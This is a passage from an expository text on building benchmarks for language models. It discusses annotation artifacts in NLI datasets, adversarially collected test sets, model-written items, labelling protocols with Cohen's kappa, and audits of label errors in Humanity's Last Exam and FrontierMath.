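The third criterion is statistical power, which means having enough items to detect any difference between models that matters. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 per cent. An improvement from 98 to 98.1 per cent removes the same share of the remaining errors, a twentieth, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. The usual formula for the standard error gives a factor of about twelve, because scores near 100 per cent vary less. Even twelve times as many would be tens of thousands of items, and Bowman and Dahl estimate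 that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

A benchmark should rank a model without harmful social biases above an otherwise equal model that has them. Bowman and Dahl doubt that anyone can remove all bias from the test data, so they recommend separate bias tests alongside the main score, as SuperGLUE does with Winogender.

### Why no source guarantees validity

Text that people wrote for their own reasons seems an obvious source of valid items, but it may not provide what a benchmark needs. A task like NLI needs two related texts, and people rarely write one sentence and then another to compare with it. Search engines receive real questions, but their users mostly ask what they think a search engine can answer. Other tasks, such as guessing a missing word, need only one text, but success at them may depend more on knowing facts than on understanding language.

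Experts can write exactly the items a test needs, and some subjects require them, such as the science questions in the GPQA benchmark. For tests of everyday language, however, the experts are usually researchers in the same field as the people whose models will be tested. Bowman and Dahl worry that these researchers will write about the phenomena their field already studies. That focus is useful in a diagnostic set aimed at known weaknesses, but a general benchmark should also reveal problems that nobody was looking for.

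Crowdworkers cost less and don't share the researchers' preoccupations. With simple instructions, though, they have tended to produce repetitive, easy items.

In adversarial filtering, the builder keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. This removes items that a model can solve by a trivial trick, but it also removes items that test what the chosen model does well, so the final test may have no items on a skill that the task requires.

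Bowman and Dahl argue mostly from experience with existing datasets. Several experiments have since tested parts of their argument or provided evidence for it. Most of these experiments concern data written by crowdworkers.

### How a hypothesis gives away its label

The main failure of purpose-built data is the annotation artifact. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) looked for artifacts in SNLI by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3 per cent of the time. It was right 67.0 per cent of the time, although it looked only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On MNLI it reached about 53 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the most common label.

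Some of the correct answers were luck. If the classifier knew the label for a share k of the items and guessed among three labels for the rest, its accuracy would be

k + (1 − k)/3.

This equals 67 per cent when k is about one half. By this rough estimate, half the items in SNLI's test set reveal their labels.

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker who needed a definitely false sentence about this scene wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The pair is meant to test whether a model knows that a seller takes money. If the premise had described a woman giving sticks away, the worker's sentence would have been true.

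Workers who need to write a contradiction often just negate something in the premise, so a model can guess the label from words such as "not" and "any" without using the premise. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) counted such words in 8,500 pairs from MNLI, whose workers were asked to write contradictions. Of 208 uses of "any", 169 (81 per cent) were in contradictions, as were 407 of 461 uses of "no" (88 per cent).

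Gururangan and colleagues measured such associations with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

The PMI is zero if a word is unrelated to the label and positive if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. About a third of the MNLI pairs are contradictions, so the PMI for "no" is log(0.883/0.333), or about 0.97, before a correction that gives less weight to rare words.

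Workers often wrote entailed sentences by restating the premise in more general terms, so words like "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose that the premise doesn't mention. SNLI's instructions probably encouraged both habits, since their examples, about dogs in a field, did the same things. The word "cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

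To find out how much artifacts helped proper NLI models, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5 per cent overall, 93.4 per cent on the easy items and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The hard items may be harder for other reasons too, and the wording of some points to the wrong label. The best model's accuracy on pairs without artifacts is therefore probably between 72.7 and 86.5 per cent.

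Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a sign of those labels instead. Each item is correct on its own, but the word appears too often under some labels and too rarely under others, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing telltale words across the labels. Researchers who train on SNLI still have to correct for its artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model's strongest clues to contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

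### Pairing existing sentences

Since workers create artifacts when they write, a dataset builder might ask them only to label examples. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) compared three ways of spending the same money. In the first, workers wrote hypotheses, as in MNLI. In the second, a program searched news articles or Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences, and workers labelled each pair. In the third, the program paired English sentences from Wikipedia with roughly matching sentences in five other languages, which it translated into English. For $1,791, Vania and colleagues got about 3,000 written pairs based on news or nearly 6,900 retrieved ones.

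Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each dataset and tested it on nine sets of NLI items. With news text, its accuracy averaged 56.6 per cent after training on written pairs and 52.8 after training on retrieved pairs. With Wikipedia text, the averages were 53.6 for written pairs, 53.8 for retrieved pairs and 48.7 for translated ones. They also used each dataset for extra training before five SuperGLUE tasks. The written pairs hardly changed RoBERTa's average score, and the others lowered it by about four to five points, but BERT gained slightly from every dataset. They conclude that having crowdworkers write examples is still the best method known. The RoBERTa results mostly support this, but they concern training data, and a test set has different requirements.

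The retrieved pairs may make a better test set than the written ones, because their labels appear harder to guess from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only model scored 47.8 per cent on the written news pairs, where always choosing the most common label would score 38.1 per cent. On the retrieved pairs it scored 38.8 per cent, below the 44.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

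But the retrieved pairs had a different artifact. In the news test set, the two sentences of an entailed pair shared 69 per cent of their combined vocabulary, compared with about 21 per cent for other pairs. A model could therefore often recognise entailment by counting shared words. A hypothesis-only test cannot detect this because it leaves out the premise, so a builder should also test whether simple features of the whole item, such as word overlap and length, predict the label.

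### Changing what writers start from

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman and colleagues still had people write the examples but varied the task. They employed 19 professional annotators, about ten on each version, and collected 8,500 pairs per version. In the baseline version, annotators read a sentence from Wikipedia and wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis from scratch. In another, they read a whole paragraph before writing. In two others, they edited text that was already provided, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere.

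The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each version's own data, with the whole pair as input and with only the hypothesis as input.

| Version | Whole pair | Hypothesis only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes, one sentence as premise | 84.8 | 57.9 | 26.9 |
| Empty boxes, paragraph as premise | 78.3 | 48.3 | 30.0 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 82.9 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 82.5 | 45.1 | 37.4 |

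Editing the premise lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by 17.5 points but whole-pair accuracy by only 1.9. Models could therefore solve the items about as well as before, but their success depended much more on comparing the two sentences. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell because all three hypotheses start from the premise's words, so annotators have less need of "never" or "nobody". For example, one premise said that people believe a standpoint "to promote" a right of Deaf people, and an annotator made a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote".

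In a fifth version, annotators had to write sentences that were true of only one of two similar premises, or false of only one. Bowman and colleagues found no simple way to collect neutral pairs like this, so this version has only two labels and its results are not comparable with those in the table.

The study's title mentions negative results because its main purpose was to find better training data, and the four new versions did worse than the baseline. Extra training on the baseline pairs raised RoBERTa's SuperGLUE average from 67.3 to 72.2, while the other versions raised it only to between 69.2 and 70.3. Bowman and colleagues suspect that empty boxes encourage useful creativity, and they consider the artifacts a tolerable side effect in training data, but they say the other versions may help with evaluation data. Editing also took no longer than writing, at three to four minutes per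 premise. A benchmark builder would still have to check the labels, which Bowman and colleagues did not do because they weren't making a test set.

### Training the writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, varied how crowdworkers learned to write questions. They randomly assigned workers to four groups and asked them to read a passage and write two four-option multiple-choice questions about it. One group received only the instructions. Another also had to explain what made each question difficult.

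Workers in the other two groups took a tutorial and then did three practice rounds, with feedback after each. Three researchers graded the questions in one group, and fellow workers did most of the grading in the other. After each round, the weakest fifth had to leave. Each group produced about 1,500 questions.

To measure difficulty, Nangia and colleagues compared two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, with people on questions where all the annotators agreed on the answer. They also tested how often RoBERTa picked the right answer when given only the passage and the four options, without the question. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

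| Group | People's lead over RoBERTa (points) | People's lead over UnifiedQA (points) | RoBERTa without the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9 |
| Feedback from workers | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7 |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0 |

Expert feedback doubled people's lead over RoBERTa and UnifiedQA and made the answers harder to guess. With 271 to 340 questions per group, the RoBERTa result is unlikely to be chance, but the UnifiedQA result is less certain. The benefit of feedback also depends on removing ambiguous questions. On the full sample that annotators checked, people led UnifiedQA by 3.0 points with expert feedback and 3.3 without it. A builder who trains writers to produce harder questions therefore also needs to pay for enough checking to remove the ambiguous ones.

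Writing explanations did not help, perhaps because workers put little effort into them. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near copies of others, and nearly all were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Feedback from fellow workers was less useful because they often disagreed about what was good. Agreement was 0.33 among workers and 0.65 among experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

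Expert grading took about half an hour per worker. Nangia and colleagues paid trained workers for practice questions that were later discarded, which brought workers' pay to $3.76 per usable question, compared with $1.75 for the group that received only instructions. The trained workers' later questions also cost $1.75 each, so training is better value for a large dataset.

Even the questions from expert-trained writers were easier for models than those in two older datasets, CosmosQA and QuAIL. Workers on both older datasets had instructions to write certain kinds of question, such as ones about causes or the order of events. Nangia and colleagues think this suggests that mild restrictions help, although the older datasets also used different kinds of text.

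Experts can also correct a crowdsourced dataset. Bowman and Dahl describe projects in which experts added items to fill gaps or counteract artifacts. They also mention OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset improved by small interventions such as paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words.

### Asking people to fool a model

In adversarial collection, writers try to produce items that a model gets wrong, and they see at once whether it has answered correctly. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, with 984 crowdworkers, of whom 741 wrote questions. The writers saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers were phrases in the text. A third of the data came from workers trying to fool BERT, a third from workers trying to fool another model, ELECTRA,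 and a third from workers who saw no model. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and the first two groups also received $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. RoBERTa did 6 to 10 points better on earlier adversarial test sets after training on questions that fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But when they tested BERT on 12 outside datasets, it did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions, and by more than ten points on six.

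The experiment tested adversarial questions as training data, but what the questions ask about also matters for benchmarks. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues think that BERT was good at dates, so workers learned not to ask about them. A test made only from the questions that fooled BERT would have had about a third as many questions about dates as an ordinary one, which is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl warned about. The effect was weaker in a random sample of everything the same workers wrote, whether or not it fooled BERT, where 103 questions began with "when". A builder can therefore limit the loss by also keeping items that the model answered correctly.

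### Whether an adversarial test is fair

Bowman and Dahl's other objection is that an adversarial test rewards models for being different from the adversary, even if they are not better. Suppose there are 1,000 possible items and the adversary gets 100 of them wrong. Those 100 become the test. Model B also gets 100 wrong, but only 50 of them are on the test, so it scores 50 per cent. Model C gets only 60 wrong, but all 60 are on the test, so it scores 40 per cent. B ranks above C, although C answers 94 per cent of all 1,000 items correctly and B only 90 per cent.

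The best-known adversarial benchmark in NLI is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Crowdworkers received a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage entails this, but the model labeled it neutral. At least two other people had to confirm the label of each hypothesis that fooled the model, and the test sets contain only these confirmed examples. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and had workers try to fool it.

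Nie and colleagues defend the benchmark against the criticism that it targets one model. In the second and third rounds, the adversary was a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points, and the program picked one at random each time. These models scored about 20 per cent on their own round's test set, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues infer that workers had found weaknesses shared by that class of model. They also point out that the method works with any adversary, so a builder could use a more varied group.

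The paper's own results show why variety would matter. The table compares three models trained on the same NLI data, including data from all three rounds.

| Test set | Adversary | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | None | 86.0 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| Round 1 | BERT | 57.4 | 67.6 | 73.8 |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3 | 50.7 | 48.9 |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5 | 48.3 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 5 points on ordinary data, by more than 16 where BERT was the adversary, and by less than 1 where RoBERTa was. XLNet, which was never the adversary, trails RoBERTa on MNLI and in the first round but leads in the other two. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 items, so some of these differences are uncertain, but together they fit the objection well. Nie and colleagues conclude that the three models have different weaknesses. Using several versions of RoBERTa kept workers from exploiting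 the quirks of a single copy, but the versions still shared RoBERTa's weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem on a larger scale by filtering four existing datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. For each adversary, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text, removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. With the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45 per cent on MNLI, where most had scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering.

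All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when they were the adversary used to select the examples. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was the adversary. Some of this was expected, since a few items can change the order of models that all score between 35 and 45 per cent. But the more models a builder filters examples against, the less meaningful the resulting ranking is.

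Filtering also favoured items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and some of these may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Adversarial NLI is better protected against this because people checked every test item. A linguist who examined 500 items from each round found only 3 to 4 per cent ambiguous or debatable.

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI. Most scored at chance in the second and third rounds. The largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better, while RoBERTa scored well below chance. The researchers consider two collected datasets too few for strong conclusions, but they advise builders to test many different models and not to judge a benchmark's difficulty by the adversary's score. Adversarial NLI is therefore a reasonable test of whether later models have overcome RoBERTa's weaknesses, but a poor way to compare RoBERTa with its rivals.

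Bowman and Dahl think adversarial writing is better used in occasional contests, where people write questions to fool each of several models and the organisers compare how hard each model is to fool. Adversarial NLI includes a simple measure of this kind. In the first round, 18.3 per cent of the hypotheses led to confirmed model errors, but only 8.1 per cent did in the second, so the newer model was harder to fool.

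### Items written by language models

Nearly a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contain items generated by a language model. This approach is appealing because a model can write thousands of items for less than a crowdworker would charge for a few dozen. Vania and colleagues considered the idea in 2020 but warned that it might introduce hard-to-diagnose biases.

Artifacts are one bias that researchers can measure. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) uses three NLI datasets written by language models, one of them by GPT-4. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses, without the premises, correctly labelled about 72 per cent of SNLI's test items and 88 per cent of GPT-4's. A simpler classifier based only on individual words scored 64 and 82 per cent. Both classifiers had learned only the habits of SNLI's crowdworkers,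 yet they predicted the labels of GPT-4's examples more accurately than those of the crowdworkers' examples.

GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during training, or it may have found the same shortcuts when given the same task. Either way, replacing the crowdworkers with a model did not avoid their mistakes. Using several models may not help much either. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that language models write in similar ways. Newer models may write differently, which a builder can check by running the same test on just a few thousand generated items.

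Labels from the generating model can also favour that model. Suppose a model writes both the questions and the answers, and 5 per cent of its answers are wrong. If it repeats its mistakes when tested, it scores 100 per cent, while a model that makes no mistakes scores 95. Models with similar training may share some of these errors and gain an advantage too. Removing questions on which several models disagree would make the labels more reliable, but it would also remove many of the hardest questions. Keeping only questions that a model fails brings back the problems of adversarial filtering. Phang and colleagues warn that using models to create datasets in these ways could produce a harmful feedback loop.

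The risk is smaller when the answer does not depend on the generating model, as when a program can calculate the product of two numbers or a person can check an answer against a document. The questions' topics still come from the model, so the builder should compare the questions with a list of what the test needs to cover. It also makes sense to report the generating model's score separately, because that model wrote the questions.

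## Writing instructions, collecting labels and finding errors

Whoever writes the items, someone has to decide which answers count as correct. A program can compute some answers, such as the product of two numbers, but many labels are judgements that several people have to make consistently, hundreds or thousands of times. This takes clear instructions, annotators who follow them, and a way to find wrong labels.

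### From a first batch to written instructions

A sociologist who wants to test whether a model can find reports of protests in newspaper articles should label about 50 articles alone before hiring anyone. Some will be easy to label, such as a report of a march through the capital or a football result. Others might cover a strike, a silent vigil, or the anniversary of a 1968 demonstration. The question "Does this article report a protest?" does not settle these cases, so the sociologist has to decide each one and write down the reason. These notes become the first draft of the instructions.

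A tiny first version also shows whether the plan works. If only one of the 50 articles mentions a protest, or the best available model already labels them all correctly, the sociologist can change the plan before paying anyone.

Paid annotators should join soon afterwards, while the instructions are still rough. They will make mistakes at first, and the sociologist will spend a lot of time answering questions and rewriting the instructions. But newcomers quickly find gaps that someone who has studied protests for years tends to miss.

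Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, apply the rules of good survey questions to labelling. They advise builders to keep definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, to write for a tenth-grade reading level or lower, and to ask about one thing at a time. "Was the protest large and peaceful?" has no good answer if the protest was a large riot. Even small design choices affect the labels. In an experiment they describe, which compared five designs of the same task, annotators marked between 52 and 59 per cent of the items as offensive language and between 27 and 34 per cent as hate speech, depending on the design. Eckman and colleagues also recommend showing items to each annotator in a different random order, because people compare each item with the one before and get tired towards the end.

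In *From Annotation to Validation*, Raedsch (2026) studied how people label medical images. Instructions with example pictures led to better labels, while longer text alone did not measurably improve them and sometimes made them worse. Raedsch also examined the internal checks that professional annotation companies routinely add. These improved the labels only marginally, and on a limited budget, better instructions improved them more. One likely reason is that a checker using the same vague instructions will accept the same mistakes. The checks helped more with some kinds of image than with others, so Raedsch suggests using them selectively.

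These results come from images, where a picture can show the edge of an object. The nearest equivalent for text is a worked example with a short explanation. The sociologist's instructions might include an article about a strike that counts as a protest because workers marched to the town hall, and another about a strike that does not count because they only stayed at home.

### Piloting, training and collecting

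Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend labelling in batches. After annotators label a batch, the builder checks its quality. If the quality is too low, the builder clarifies the instructions, retrains the annotators or returns the batch for correction. The first few batches serve as the pilot. Once the process is stable, the builder can make batches larger and check less often.

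In the sociologist's pilot, two annotators might independently label the same 100 articles and then explain every label on which they differ. Each round needs new articles because the annotators have already discussed the old ones. If a rule changes, the sociologist has to recheck the labels from earlier rounds, or the dataset will contain strikes labelled under two rules.

Many builders seem to skip these steps. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labelled or checked the data. The papers rarely mentioned pilots, annotator training or working in repeated rounds. Klie and colleagues rated most of the projects as good or excellent, but 30 per cent as below standard. Some builders may have taken steps they did not report, but a reader judging the dataset cannot know this.

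According to Eckman and colleagues, dataset builders often send annotators a PDF of instructions, start full labelling immediately and check quality only at the end. They recommend that annotators first pass a test on a "gold set", a small number of items that the builder has labelled carefully. The gold set should include borderline cases, since almost anyone can label a clear case such as a march. The builder can also mix gold items into the normal work to detect when an annotator becomes careless or starts to apply a rule differently.

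During the main collection, several annotators label each item without seeing one another's answers. The number of labels per item depends mostly on the budget. Where annotators disagree, the builder can take the majority label, ask an expert to decide, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators who are usually right. Klie and colleagues found that most projects used majority voting, and only three datasets reported using a statistical model. Majority voting is simple, but a vote of three to two produces the same final label as a vote of five to none. The builder should therefore keep the individual labels, which show which items are doubtful.

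The last step is an audit, in which an experienced person relabels a random sample without seeing the existing labels. Klie and colleagues found that audit samples were often too small to support the error rates that papers reported. If the auditor finds 5 errors in 100 items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. To estimate an error rate near 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs about

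0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 456 items.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement after a pilot is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Suppose the sociologist's annotators labelled 100 articles as follows.

| | B: protest | B: no protest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: protest** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: no protest** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
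| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A and B agreed on 85 articles. But they would have agreed on some articles even if they had labelled them at random, with A choosing "protest" 30 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. Both would then have chosen "protest" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5 per cent of the articles and "no protest" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5 per cent, so they would have agreed on 60 per cent.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the annotators achieved. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

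κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose that protests are rarer in another batch of 100 articles. A marks 12 articles as protests and B marks 7, but only 2 articles are on both lists. They still agree on 85 articles, because both label 83 of them "no protest". Chance agreement is now about 83 per cent, and kappa falls to 0.13. This low value is a useful warning, because A and B rarely agree on which articles report a protest. Because kappa depends on how common the labels are, a value of 0.6 does not necessarily mean equally good agreement on two different datasets. Klie and colleagues criticise papers that report agreement without interpreting it. A builder can usually learn more from the full table of labels than from kappa alone.

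Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. If each makes independent mistakes on 8 per cent of the articles, they agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85 per cent. If both also misread the instructions in the same way, so that they aim for the wrong label on a tenth of the articles, they still agree on about 85 per cent, but each is right on only 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 84 per cent, instead of 92. Only comparing their labels with carefully settled ones would reveal the problem.

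Kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so on a scale from "harmless" to "very offensive", a difference of one step counts the same as a difference of four. Weighted versions of kappa correct this. The builder also can't tell from kappa why annotators disagreed, which they need to know before addressing the disagreement.

### Why annotators disagree

Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless mistakes, unclear instructions and legitimate disagreement. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask the annotators to look at a disputed item again and explain their answers.

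| Cause | What happens on a second look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One annotator sees the mistake and changes the label | Correct it, and retrain or replace annotators who often make such mistakes |
| Unclear instructions | The annotators applied different rules | Settle the rule, add an example and relabel similar items |
| Legitimate disagreement | Both understand the rule, but read the text or the world differently | Discard the item, adopt a convention or keep several answers |

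Clearer instructions do not remove every disagreement. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, note that annotators may still disagree after extensive training, and that the instructions themselves sometimes cause the disagreement. Bowman and Dahl note that in Natural Questions, a collection of questions people asked Google, 36 per cent of annotators' short answers differed significantly from the majority answer.

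Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A test of logical inference would lose little if its builder discarded this disputed item. But discarding every disputed item leaves only clear cases, which is a serious loss for a test of content moderation, because moderators spend much of their time on unclear ones.

The builder could also adopt a convention, such as "a sandwich has separate pieces of bread". Annotators will then agree, but the item now tests whether a model follows this convention. The model and anyone providing the human baseline should therefore get the annotators' instructions. The crowdworkers who scored so badly on Quora's question pairs in GLUE had to guess the convention from examples.

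A third option is to keep all the answers. If 80 of 100 people say that a burrito is not a sandwich, the builder can compare the probability a model gives that answer with 80 per cent instead of marking a single answer as right. This takes many labels per item, and the builder has to report whose opinions they are. Eckman and colleagues warn that a majority opinion is not an objective truth. In their example, a mostly straight group of annotators may rate a hostile tweet about gay people as harmless.

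Keeping disputed items and scoring them by majority label gives models an unfair advantage over people. Bowman and Dahl note that a model can learn from the training set how annotators typically answer, and so do better than any single annotator. Suppose a tenth of the items are disputed and 60 per cent of people choose the majority label on each. A model that has learned to predict the majority label gets all of these right, while an individual gets 60 per cent of them. These items put the model 4 points ahead of the person on the whole test, even though the person made no mistakes.

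### Error rates in well-known datasets

Klie and colleagues collected estimates of the share of wrong labels in four widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Name the object in a picture | 5.8% |
| CoNLL-2003 (test set) | Find names of people, places and organisations | 6.1% |
| TACRED | Identify how two things in a text are related | 23.9% |
| GoEmotions | Recognise the emotion in a comment | Up to 30% |

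The ImageNet estimate comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) and Vasudevan and colleagues (2022). ImageNet's creators had found only 0.3 per cent of the labels wrong in the categories they checked. Part of the difference may be due to what counts as an error, since some ImageNet labels name a visible object that is not the main subject of the picture. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states what the labels were supposed to describe.

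Label errors also make real failures harder to notice. If the best models all score about 95 per cent and people assume the labels are wrong on the items the models miss, nobody looks for the real failures among them. Gevers and colleagues cite evidence that label errors hide unreliable behaviour in this way.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of a dataset's error rate, but when errors are rare, auditors spend most of their time confirming correct labels. They can find more errors per hour by starting with items on which strong models disagree with the label. However, the error rate among these items is not an estimate for the whole dataset, and the method misses wrong labels that the models share. If the builder corrects only labels that lowered the models' scores, scores will rise partly because of how the auditor searched. Auditors can reduce this bias by also checking a random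 sample of items on which the models agree with the label.

### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Paying experts to write new questions might avoid such errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a prominent attempt, with 2,500 questions from many academic fields. It was made by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a large group of contributors. They explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that they wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90 per cent on MMLU.

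In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using its own AI agents and review by human experts, it found that 29 per cent of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, directly conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

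One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so the contents of an ampule should be used immediately. The label therefore looks wrong. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. People have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson. It is probably a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases do not include it. The question itself is at fault, because the answer depends on whether an element that may be neither noble nor a gas counts as a noble gas.

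FutureHouse blames how the makers collected the questions. Contributors could submit a question only after showing that leading models got it wrong. Reviewers then assessed the questions but did not have to verify the full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. After publication, the makers invited the public to report errors.

The first rule, which keeps only questions that leading models fail, can raise the share of wrong answers in a dataset. Suppose that experts write 1,000 questions and give a wrong answer to 50 of them. Leading models fail these 50 because a correct answer does not match the official one. If the models also fail 20 per cent of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those are also kept, and the share of wrong answers rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent (50 in 240). If better models fail only 5 per cent of the sound questions, about half of the questions kept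 have wrong answers. Careful checking is therefore more important under this rule, and increasingly so as models improve.

Scale AI responded with a new expert review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. Experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers, or 25 per cent if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The makers say the second standard is closer to FutureHouse's, so the two results are not far apart. They also argue that experts often disagree about difficult subjects such as health. This is fair, but it is a weak defence of the questions. The makers had asked for an objectively correct answer with only one reading, and a question on which qualified people disagree fails that requirement, whichever of them is right.

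*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the accompanying solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions (27 per cent) passed unchanged.

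The team then tried to repair questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers reliably. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections that kept each question's original purpose, and a third group chose among the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, each with a note on the kind of expertise that could settle it.

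These figures do not mean that 73 per cent of the official answers were wrong, because the audit also recorded flaws in notation and in the written solutions, and the team deliberately classed a question as uncertain when they could not be sure. The effect of the errors is clearer from the scores of eight models, which rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised benchmark, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the scores on other questions hardly changed, roughly a quarter of the questions must have had such an error, since a gain of 35 points on a quarter of a test raises the average by about 9. Some of the gain may also have arisen because the experts saw the models' answers while making their decisions, which could have nudged them towards answers that models tend to give.

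In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from HLE's original makers. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models tested, answered 78 per cent of the reasoning questions and 58 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly. A strong model will rarely match a wrong official answer, so probably no more than about a fifth of the reasoning questions still have wrong official answers. The same argument gives a higher limit of about two fifths for the knowledge questions. A model may miss a knowledge question because the fact is obscure or because the official answer is wrong, and only people who check the questions can tell which.

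### Errors that expert mathematicians missed

Mathematics should be easier to check than biology, because experts rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. FrontierMath consists of original problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the benchmark thoroughly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

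GSM8K's makers, by comparison, estimated an error rate of about 1.7 per cent. Any careful adult can check a grade-school problem in a minute or two, but few people can solve a FrontierMath problem, and each problem takes them hours or days. Commissioning experts gives a builder control over what a question tests, but checking the answers becomes more expensive as the questions get harder. The budget for an expert benchmark should therefore include paying a second expert to solve each problem without seeing the first expert's answer.

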